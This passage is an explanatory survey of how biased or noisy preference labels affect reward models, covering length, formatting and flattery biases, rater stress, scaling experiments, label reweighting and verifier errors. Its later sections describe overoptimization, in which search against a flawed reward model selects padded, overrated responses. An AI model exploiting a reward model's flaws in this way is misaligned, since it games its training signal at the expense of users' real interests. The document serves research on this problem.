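A shift that always goes in the same direction can also be harmless if it applies equally to both responses. If a generous rater adds a point to every score, two responses that should get 3 and 2 get 4 and 3. The difference is still 1, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. The shift doesn't cancel if the scale has a maximum of 5 and the true scores are 5 and 4, because both responses then get a 5. It also doesn't cancel if the generous rater scores one response and a strict rater scores the other. Asking one person to compare the two responses directly avoids both problems.

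A bias therefore influences a direct comparison only if it affects the two responses differently. A preference for long responses does this whenever the responses differ in length.

### How much length matters

Yang and colleagues tested this preference directly with their lawyers. In the original pairs, the answer written at the higher quality level was also the longer one 99.3 percent of the time, so the researchers could not tell whether the lawyers were choosing quality or length. The researchers kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs.

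The excellent answer's share of the votes fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop is wide, from 11 to 41 points, but even an 11-point drop is substantial.

The Bradley–Terry model can separate the effects of quality and length if length helped the excellent answer in the first round as much as it hurt it in the second. The vote shares correspond to score differences of 0.86 and −0.25. Their midpoint, about 0.3, is the effect of quality. The distance from the midpoint to either value, about 0.56, is the effect of length, which was almost twice as large in these pairs. Yang and colleagues made a similar calculation in percentage points and found that about 66 percent of the excellent answers' original advantage was associated with length.

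They caution that this effect may not be a bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful material, and in law a longer answer often covers more exceptions. But in the original study the lawyers spent a median of less than two minutes per comparison, and some answers differed in length by more than a thousand words. They almost certainly didn't read every answer closely, and some of them probably used length as a sign of thoroughness.

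The association is weaker in public datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that an AI model applying the rule "prefer the longer response" matched 57.1 percent of human labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on AI responses, and 57.7 percent of those from PRISM. These figures can't distinguish a bias toward length from a preference for the extra content.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate such features by having an AI model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of responses, with three people per pair. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12). Most questions were one sentence long, and people who can easily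 read both answers may recognize padding and jargon better than lawyers comparing long documents.

### Formatting, confidence and flattery

List formatting was an exception. In 2,500 examples from a widely used collection of preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was structured, for example as a list, it had won 65.5 percent of the time. When only one response used jargon, it had won 54.4 percent of the time. Structured responses may also have been better in other ways, but the rewritten pairs suggest that formatting itself matters. In those pairs, reward models preferred the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

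Whether preferring a list is an error depends on the rater's reason. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and choosing it for that reason is reasonable. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing AI responses, warns that some voters may rely on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully. It also notes that many of these effects reflect ordinary tendencies in human judgment rather than annotation errors. Even so, a reward model trained on such choices may learn to score a false answer higher because it is a list.

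The evidence that human raters favor a confident tone is weaker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels, but it gives no effect size. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines assertiveness bias as favoring confident answers over hedged ones and tests AI judges for it by changing features of a response that are irrelevant to the task. Those results may not apply to people. Human raters plausibly reward confidence, but these sources don't establish how often.

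Studies seem to conflict on whether people prefer flattery and agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and compared ordinary responses with flattering versions that agreed excessively. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

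The difference may come from whose opinion the response agreed with. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters read responses to someone else, and the flattery was often obvious. People who vote on responses to their own questions may be more receptive to agreement. The experiment found no sign of a large effect on outside raters, but with 100 pairs it couldn't rule out an effect of several percentage points in either direction. It also didn't test how users react when a response confirms their own views.

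### Stressed and tired raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the rater's condition, like the response features discussed above, can shift labels in one direction. They focus mainly on prolonged stress or distress, which might make raters favor responses they otherwise wouldn't, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. Tiredness could have a similar effect if it leads raters to choose whichever response is easier to read.

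Suppose raters choose a careful response over a soothing one 60 percent of the time when rested and 30 percent of the time when stressed. If 40 percent of the labels come from stressed raters, the careful response gets only 48 percent of the votes. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would give about the same result, even if every rater worked independently.

Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, so each additional label provides less new information. If the errors of every pair of raters have a correlation of 0.05, the average of 100 labels is about as precise as the average of 17 independent ones, and adding more labels can't make it more precise than the average of 20 independent ones.

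Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate content or label harmful material, and that there is less direct evidence for people who compare responses. Stress could carry over if the same workers do both kinds of task, or it could come from distressing material in the comparisons. Researchers would need records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments to test either explanation, and public datasets usually lack them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency. Temporary states could still matter, but this finding isn't evidence that they do.

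### When a majority vote makes the label worse

Suppose a long response is slightly worse than a short one, with a true score difference of −0.5. Raters who judged only quality would choose the long response 38 percent of the time. Now suppose its length adds 1 to its apparent score. The difference becomes +0.5, and

P(long response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62 percent

A majority vote then makes the label worse, as it did for the black wolves that most annotators called bears. The table shows how often the majority would choose the worse response if the raters decided independently.

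| Number of raters | Without the length effect | With the length effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 11 | 20% | 80% |
| 51 | 4% | 96% |
| 101 | 1% | 99% |

With the length effect, the majority of 101 raters is wrong about 99 percent of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices exactly learns a difference of +0.5 instead of −0.5. We can't rely on Muslimani and colleagues' loss function here either, because its guarantee requires an error rate below one half on every pair.

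The length effect reverses a preference only when the worse response is longer and the true difference is less than 1. If the better response leads by more than that, most raters still choose it, and if the better response is longer, the bias makes raters more likely to choose it. A dataset can therefore have a moderate overall error rate and still favor the wrong response in most close pairs where the better one is shorter.

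Checking how often raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem. In this example, two raters agree 53 percent of the time, so the responses appear to be about equally good. If the length effect were 3.5 instead of 1, about 95 percent of raters would choose the worse response and two raters would agree 91 percent of the time. A developer who kept only the pairs with high agreement would discard the first pair and keep the second.

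## What happened when preference datasets grew

Developers can find out how much these errors matter by training reward models on larger and larger sets of preference labels and checking what improves. The first large test used votes from public forums.

### Pretraining on forum votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted reward models that could learn from a few hundred or a few thousand careful human comparisons. They added a round of training between the language model's pretraining on text and the final fine-tuning on those comparisons. In this round, the model learned to tell popular forum replies from less popular ones.

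The researchers made 5.8 million pairs from StackExchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. On StackExchange, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Two answers could form a pair only if their scores differed, so answers with 3 and 12 upvotes (scores of 2 and 4) qualified, but answers with 8 and 10 (both 3) did not. Among popular answers, this rule excludes pairs whose order a few chance votes could have decided. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia pages where an editor had undone suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as the better version.

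They then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, such as choosing the better of two summaries or the more sensible continuation of a description. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra round of training clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. Larger image networks had also gained more than smaller ones from training on hashtags.

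Models trained only to pick the winning reply did better than models without the extra round of training when the fine-tuning set was very small, but worse when it was larger. Askell and colleagues suspected that these models had learned trivial features, such as the length of a reply. The problem disappeared when they also trained the models to predict the text of the winning reply word by word.

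Simplifying the labels helped too. The model learned to call each reply "good" or "bad" instead of ranking two replies against each other. This raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers suggested that a detailed ranking of forum replies may conflict with the ranking the model has to learn later. To test this, they put 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order, pretrained models on scrambled versions of the order, and fine-tuned them on the correct one. Models needed more correct pairs as the scrambling increased, and beyond a certain amount of scrambling they did worse than a model with no pretraining. Each scrambled order was consistent, so the models learned systematic errors that they then had to unlearn.

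### Fifteen million pairs and three sizes of model

Askell and colleagues had studied how votes help later fine-tuning. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues studied what a reward model learns from the votes themselves as the number of votes grows. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million StackExchange pairs. They counted a questioner's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. Each pair appeared only once in training, so the models had little opportunity to memorize individual labels.

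To test whether pairs with nearly equal votes were the noisiest, the researchers trained separate models on pairs that were 1 or 2 votes apart and pairs that were at least 11 apart. The two models agreed with Chatbot Arena votes about equally often, 63.1 and 62.5 percent of the time. The model trained on wider gaps did better on RewardBench (85.2 against 79.9 percent) but worse on RM-Bench, which includes subtle mistakes (71.1 against 75.2 percent). A wide gap makes it less likely that chance decided the winner, but it doesn't remove a preference that most voters share. The mixed results suggest that random voting errors were not the main limit on these models.

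### What improved and what did not

Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as the number of training pairs increased. The results depended on what each set tested.

| Kind of test | Examples | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting flawed answers | Inserted factual errors, well-written replies that miss the question | Loss fell steadily at all three model sizes |
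| Objective tasks | Mathematics, code, science questions | Loss fell on all tests for the 72-billion model, on some for the 7-billion model and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective judgments | Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, preferences labeled by GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling or began to rise |

The strongest evidence for larger datasets is that the models got better at detecting flawed answers. They learned to reject fluent but off-topic replies, which might fool a reward model, without any labels made for that purpose. Wang and colleagues concluded that weakness in detecting such replies may come from too little training data.

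On objective tasks, more data helped only if the model was large enough. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. StackExchange may be an unusually good source for such tasks because readers can check many of its answers, for instance by running the code. When readers can't check the answers, their votes may contain more shared errors.

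The lack of progress on subjective judgments could mean that the models learned nothing more about what people prefer, or that they improved in ways the tests scored as mistakes. Wang and colleagues favored the second explanation. Their models rewarded length and formatting less as training continued, while Chatbot Arena's voters and GPT-4 still rewarded both.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues fitted a correction for length, lists, headings and bold text to each test set, so that a model wouldn't be penalized for differing from the judges' taste in style. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labeled tests, but training on more data still didn't improve the results. On HelpSteer2, the most carefully labeled of the three sets, the correction hardly changed the results. Style therefore explains only part of the failure,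 and they left the rest as an open question.

The choice of judge also affected how much data seemed useful. In another experiment, the reward models chose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and an AI judge evaluated the chosen responses. On AlpacaEval, where the judge picks the output that people would prefer, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for concise answers, results improved until 10 million pairs. The chosen responses became shorter as training continued, which helped their scores on Arena-Hard and hurt them on AlpacaEval.

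### The same number of votes from three forums

Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also tried filtering two of the sets with an existing reward model, discarding every pair in which that model scored the losing reply higher. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each resulting model chose the right response.

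| Training pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 |

The choice of forum changed the RewardBench score by up to 15 points when the number of pairs was the same. The model trained on Reddit votes agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters only slightly more often than chance. The subject of the questions mattered much less. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well as one trained on the whole site, even at predicting general preferences.

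Filtering made Quora's votes nearly as useful as StackExchange's, although it left fewer of them. Filtering did little for StackExchange, whose moderators already remove many poor replies. A developer with Quora votes would probably gain more from filtering them than from collecting another million pairs.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argued against filtering. Models they trained on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected chose the right response on RewardBench only 16 to 20 percent of the time. Random labels would have given about 50 percent, so the rejected labels contained a consistent pattern. With their choices reversed, these models would have been right 80 to 84 percent of the time, about as often as models trained on the pairs the filter had kept. The researchers took this as a sign that the rejected votes reflected genuine preferences, and they warned that a model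 trained on filtered data learns to copy the filter.

The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the rejected votes were genuine preferences. The filter rejected these pairs because their labels contradicted its output. If voters had made purely random mistakes, the ones the filter caught would also have consistently favored the worse response.

### How more votes weakened a preference for length

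*WorldPM* also contains the best evidence that more data can reduce a bias. Wang and colleagues divided held-out StackExchange pairs into those where the longer answer had won and those where the shorter one had. Early in training, the model chose the winner 82 percent of the time in the first group and only 57 percent in the second. As the number of training pairs grew, accuracy stayed roughly the same in the first group and rose logarithmically in the second.

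The model had started with a simple rule, that longer answers are better, and then learned when the rule fails. It could do this only because the data contained counterexamples. If the longer answer won every pair, a model that looked only at length would get all of them right, its loss would approach zero, and it would have almost no error left to correct. If the longer answer wins 60 percent of the time, the best a length rule can do is give it a 60 percent chance of winning. The average loss is then 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 from giving both answers an even chance. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn what separates the long answers that win from those that lose, such as whether they are correct.

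In ordinary preference data, the shorter response often wins. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found that it won 40.3 percent of about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Careless selection can upset this balance. When they kept only the 10 percent of pairs that one automatic method rated most useful for science and coding, the shorter response won 80.6 percent. A reward model trained on this selection had a loss of 1.74 on science and coding pairs, far worse than guessing. They suggested that the model had learned to use length as a shortcut. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on another method's selection had a similar loss, although the shorter response won only 57.2 percent of those pairs. Both models were also trained on each selected pair ten times, which makes memorization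 more likely.

On StackExchange, length influenced the model's choices more than the voters' at every stage of training. The extra data reduced this gap, so it corrected an exaggeration that the model had added, but it didn't show that a model can overcome a preference for length in the votes themselves. If length adds 1 to a response's apparent score, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, unlimited votes will teach the model both the true quality and the extra point for length. Counterexamples show that quality matters too, but not that length should count for nothing. As Wang and colleagues note, a longer forum reply may be better because its author put more effort into it.

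### Fine-tuning after training on votes

Training on votes gave the model a better starting point for fine-tuning, even when it didn't directly improve agreement with subjective judgments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without training on votes first. People labeled HelpSteer2, AI labeled UltraFeedback, and RLHFlow combines several sources. Each arrow in the table goes from the percent accuracy without the votes to the percent accuracy with them. All scores include the correction for style.

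| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Misleading responses | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

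Pretraining on StackExchange votes helped most when the fine-tuning set was small. A model trained first on the votes and then on 7,000 human-labeled pairs did better on every evaluation than one trained only on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Similarly, in image recognition, pretraining on weak labels helped teams with few clean labels most. The gains from the votes were large on mathematics and code, under 2 points on Chatbot Arena votes, and inconsistent on harmlessness, which StackExchange voters rarely have to judge.

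Training on five million pairs produced a substantial part of the improvement. Training on 10 and 15 million pairs brought further gains on objective tasks, but scores on subjective tests fluctuated. Wang and colleagues had set out to show that preference modeling scales, but they concluded that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better ways of collecting and modeling judgments than on additional pretraining data.

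### Checked and unchecked pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how adding preference data affected reward models with and without label checking. They collected public preference datasets and added pairs over eight rounds. In the unchecked version, they trained on the original labels. In the checked version, people verified a small share of the pairs using search engines and other tools, and AI models judged further pairs after seeing similar ones that people had verified. The table shows the average score of reward models trained on all the pairs collected up to each point.

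| Treatment of the labels | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by people and AI | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

More data therefore helped much more after people had helped check it. The reversed pairs added another 4 points by the end, which suggests that many of the rejected labels were wrong and that the model could learn from those pairs once someone had identified the errors and the labels were reversed.

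In a later stage, Liu and colleagues added 12 million more pairs. When the new pairs were left unchecked, the resulting model was no better than the one they had started with, whereas the checked data produced its largest gains at this stage. Merging existing collections didn't help either. A model trained on all the popular public datasets together scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of a model trained on the best single one.

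Differences in the labels may explain why these results don't match the gains from StackExchange votes. The 12 million pairs that failed to help lacked original human labels, because Liu and colleagues had put the pairs with those labels into the earlier rounds. AI models had labeled much of this kind of public data, and a few AI judges can repeat the same mistakes across millions of pairs. Model size may also have contributed, since Liu and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while the clearest benefits in *WorldPM* came at 72 billion.

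### Forty-five thousand human votes against 110,000 AI labels

Driss and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They took 45,000 pairs with votes from Arena users and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 110,000 other pairs from the same site. They trained one reward model on each set and a third on both together, each with about half a billion parameters, then tested all three on 547 comparisons for difficult, specialized prompts.

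The 45,000 human votes gave a lower loss than the 110,000 AI labels. The combined set gave better results than the AI labels alone, but no better than the human votes alone, despite being more than three times as large.

Gemini agreed with the human voters on 68 percent of pairs. If its disagreements had been random, the 110,000 labels would have been worth about 14,000 human ones by the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule, and adding them should have helped somewhat. A reward model can still improve with random errors at this rate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the trend relating comparisons to reward gain persisted after random noise had changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. Driss and colleagues' experiment showed no improvement, which suggests that many of Gemini's disagreements with the voters were systematic.

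Gemini may still have been right in some cases. The test comparisons were also votes by Arena users, so the test favored a model that had learned these users' habits, good or bad. The researchers also measured loss rather than the share of correct choices, and loss can rise merely because a model is too confident or not confident enough. A larger model might have made better use of the AI labels.

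### Learning how much each label should count

The AI labels became useful when Driss and colleagues let a small clean dataset decide how much each training pair should count. They gave every pair a weight, so that the model minimized

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights, all of which start at 1. After part of a training run, they measured the model's loss on the clean set and calculated how a slightly higher weight on each pair would have changed it. They raised the weights of pairs that had lowered this loss and reduced the weights of pairs that had raised it, stopping at zero. Then they continued training with the new weights and repeated the calculation.

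When the clean set was 3,000 votes on specialized prompts, training on the weighted mixture of human and AI labels gave the best result, ahead of training on the human votes alone. The method also worked when the clean labels came from a different source. On science, mathematics and coding pairs labeled by qualified annotators or answer checkers, a model trained on all 155,000 human votes had a loss of 0.663, only slightly below the 0.693 expected from guessing. Using learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

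Clean pairs were especially useful for setting the weights. In an experiment with 33,000 votes, the researchers compared training directly on all their clean science pairs with reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest. Reserving 250 gave a lower test loss at every budget they tried. Image researchers had found something similar when they used clean captions to train a filter for web data.

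Driss and colleagues fitted a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text, so the weights need not be learned again for every dataset. The rule worked on pairs it had not seen and also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the weights depend on the clean set. In some runs, they overfit it, and the loss on new examples rose. They would also preserve any error that the clean labels share with the weak ones, such as a preference for long responses.

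### A small error that fine-tuning can leave behind

Driss and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning on a small clean set can fail to remove a systematic error, however small. Their proof uses a model that predicts a score by adding up weighted features, which is much simpler than a reward model.

Suppose each response has two main features, accuracy and length, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, along with a very large number of faint features. The correct score equals accuracy, so no other feature should affect it. Half the weak labels are exactly right. In the other half, the score is too high by δ if the response is longer than average and too low by δ if it is shorter.

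A normally distributed feature is, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. Since only half the labels contain the error, a model trained on unlimited weak labels gives length a weight of about 0.8 × 0.5 × δ, or 0.4δ. Its expected squared error on new responses is the square of this weight, about 0.16δ². More weak labels only make the estimate of this wrong weight more precise.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on n correct labels until it fits them exactly. Because there are more features than clean examples, the model can partly fit each example through its particular combination of faint features, without fully removing the weight on length. After fine-tuning, the expected squared error is still at least

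0.16 × δ² × (v / (v + n))²

where v is the combined variance of the faint features. If n equals v, at least a quarter of the original error remains. If n is nine times v, the guaranteed remainder is only 1 percent, so a larger clean set can make the problem much less serious. A larger weak set can't.

Suppose the developer could try every subset containing a fixed share of the weak examples, below one half, and keep the one whose model does best on the clean set. In this setting, the expected error would fall to zero as the number of weak examples grows, even with as few as four clean examples. So few are enough because, with this many faint features, the prediction error on new responses depends only on the weights for accuracy and length.

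The theorem assumes a linear model of numerical scores, normally distributed features, and a fixed, error-free clean set with fewer examples than features. It also assumes that fine-tuning continues until the model fits the clean labels exactly, and that the developer can search all the subsets perfectly, which is impossible with a real dataset. Driss and colleagues' practical method adjusts weights gradually, and they didn't prove that it finds the best ones. The theorem therefore shows that fine-tuning can fail in this way, but not how often it does in real reward models.

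The proof also depends on the correct half of the weak labels. If voters favored length in every comparison, the developer would have no error-free group of examples to select.

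## Optimizing against a reward model trained on faulty labels

An image classifier usually labels ordinary pictures, so if it mistakes tortoise-shell glasses for tortoises, it is wrong only about the few pictures that show such glasses. But developers use a reward model to search many responses for the highest-scoring ones, and that search can make a rare error common, as happened with the copied sentences in machine translation.

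Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in a hundred and scores the others correctly. A randomly chosen response then has a 1 percent chance of being overrated. But a best-of-100 search, which keeps the highest-scoring of 100 responses, has a 63 percent chance of selecting an overrated one, because any overrated candidate will outscore the correctly scored ones.

### Errors that keep the winner but change the score

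When fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the better response stays ahead but its lead shrinks, and large leads shrink more than small ones. If a share P of careful judges prefers response A and the flip rate is r, the share of recorded labels that favor A is r + (1 − 2r) × P. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry model learns from unlimited labels when r is 20 percent.

| True score difference | Careful judges who prefer A | Recorded labels for A | Fitted score difference |
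|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 1.39 |

Flipped labels give even a terrible response 20 percent of the wins, so the fitted reward difference can't exceed 1.39. Small differences shrink by about 40 percent and the largest by more than 80 percent.

This uneven shrinkage can change the ranking of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose response A has a true score of 4, B has 3, and a reference response has 0. Labelers compare A only with the reference, which gives A a fitted score of 1.32. They compare B with a middling response whose true score is 1.5, and compare that response with the reference. Each gap of 1.5 shrinks to about 0.80, so B gets a fitted score of 1.61 and ranks above A, even though the majority of labelers chose the better response in every comparison. More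 labels on the same pairs would make the two scores more precise but leave them wrong. Comparing A and B directly would help, as would correcting for a known flip rate.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between them, because it balances the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shrinking the scores has the same effect as raising that penalty.

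### The best of 100 responses

A bias that labelers share does more lasting damage. Suppose each response has a quality q and a length L, which are independent, normally distributed, and measured in standard deviations from the average. Padding wastes the reader's time, so the true value of a response is q − 0.5L. But the labelers prefer longer responses, so a reward model trained on their choices learns the score q + 0.5L. This model still ranks about 70 percent of random pairs correctly.

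A developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, so the winner scores about 2.80. On average it has a quality of 2.24 and a length of 1.12:

score = 2.24 + 0.5 × 1.12 = 2.80

true value = 2.24 − 0.5 × 1.12 = 1.68

With a correct reward model, the developer would have found a response worth 2.80, of equal quality but shorter than average. The biased search therefore loses 40 percent of the attainable gain. With correct scores, the developer could have done slightly better than the biased search by sampling only ten responses.

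For comparison, a second reward model gives each response a score equal to its true value plus an independent random error. The error is just large enough to lower the best-of-100 result to the same 1.68, and we assume that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels. The table shows the true value of the chosen response as the developer buys more labels.

| Number of labels | Random errors | Shared preference for length |
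|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 4 times as many | 2.33 | 1.68 |
| 100 times as many | 2.78 | 1.68 |

The two reward models look equally good at first, but more labels repair only the one with random errors.

In this simple case, choosing from more responses raises the true value even with the biased score, from 1.03 for the best of 10 to 1.68 for the best of 100 and 2.58 for the best of 10,000. The true value is always 60 percent of what a correct score would have achieved.

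### Why real quality can fall

Overoptimization means pushing a reward model's score up past the point where real quality stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explained why random noise alone shouldn't make quality fall. If the score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, a response that scores above average is expected to keep a fixed share of that lead in true value. The share is

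variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

A higher score then always means a higher expected value, although the expected value rises by less than the score. The best-of-100 example shows a similar linear relationship. The true value would fall from the start only if the reward model gave length more than twice the weight of quality.

Quality can rise and then fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the search moves away from ordinary responses. Gao and colleagues gave the example of length, having seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the optimizer produces answers so long that this is no longer true.

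A small change to the best-of-100 example reproduces this. Suppose the true value is q + 0.5L − L², so a little extra length helps but a lot hurts. A reward model that can only add up weighted features will learn q + 0.5L from ordinary responses, even if every label is correct. The response it scores highest is then worth about 1.4 more than an average response for the best of 10, 1.7 for the best of 100, 1.5 for the best of 10,000 and 0.9 for the best of a million, while its score rises throughout.

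The decline in this example comes from the model's limits, not from its labels. A more flexible model could learn where length starts to hurt if its training data included enough very long responses. More data can therefore reduce this kind of overoptimization.

### The first overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure these curves systematically. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold model's score.

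They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-N, it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100 and 10 for N = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

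where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve it.

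These results favor large datasets, but the labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their setup leaves out another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people really want. If labelers share a preference for longer answers, scores based on their judgments could keep rising after real quality has begun to fall.

### How much gain a number of labels can support

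Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. For M comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The proof depends on how many responses the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of n responses exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, so even perfect use of the labels can't yield a gain of much more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. A divergence limit of K similarly restricts the search to roughly the best of e^K responses. A developer should therefore let K grow in line with log M, since a lower limit wastes information in the labels and a higher one risks overoptimization.

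By the formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 40 percent.

The researchers tested the law by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and, for each one, found the highest true reward reached by any search of up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest model, the square-root-log curve explained 99 percent of the variation between dataset sizes, compared with 80 percent for a curve based on √M.

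Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities changed 33.6 percent of them, but the square-root curve still explained about 95 percent of the variation for the smallest model. A logarithm fitted those results equally well, so this test is stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows a square root.

The flips were independent, which is essential to the result. Each pair had its own random draw, close pairs were the most likely to flip, and the better response was always more likely to win. The proof for noisy labels also requires each response's share of wins to settle near its correct value after many comparisons. If labelers share a preference for length, the shares settle near the wrong values. In the best-of-100 example, the law would then describe growth in the biased score, and the developer would get 60 percent of that gain at any M. Nobody has yet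 tested the law with human labels, or by training a language model instead of selecting or reweighting its responses.

### The dispute over rewards for checkable tasks

Researchers can test the effects of faulty rewards more directly in mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier compares a final answer with a reference answer or runs a program on a set of tests. The language model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

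Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of common mathematics verifiers. The configurations accepted between 54 and 95 percent of correct answers that had been rewritten in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

If a verifier randomly accepts a share u of wrong answers and rejects a share v of right ones, the average training signal is multiplied by 1 − u − v. When both rates equal r, this factor is 1 − 2r. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examined whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also its outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that its analysis predicts slower learning when the factor is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

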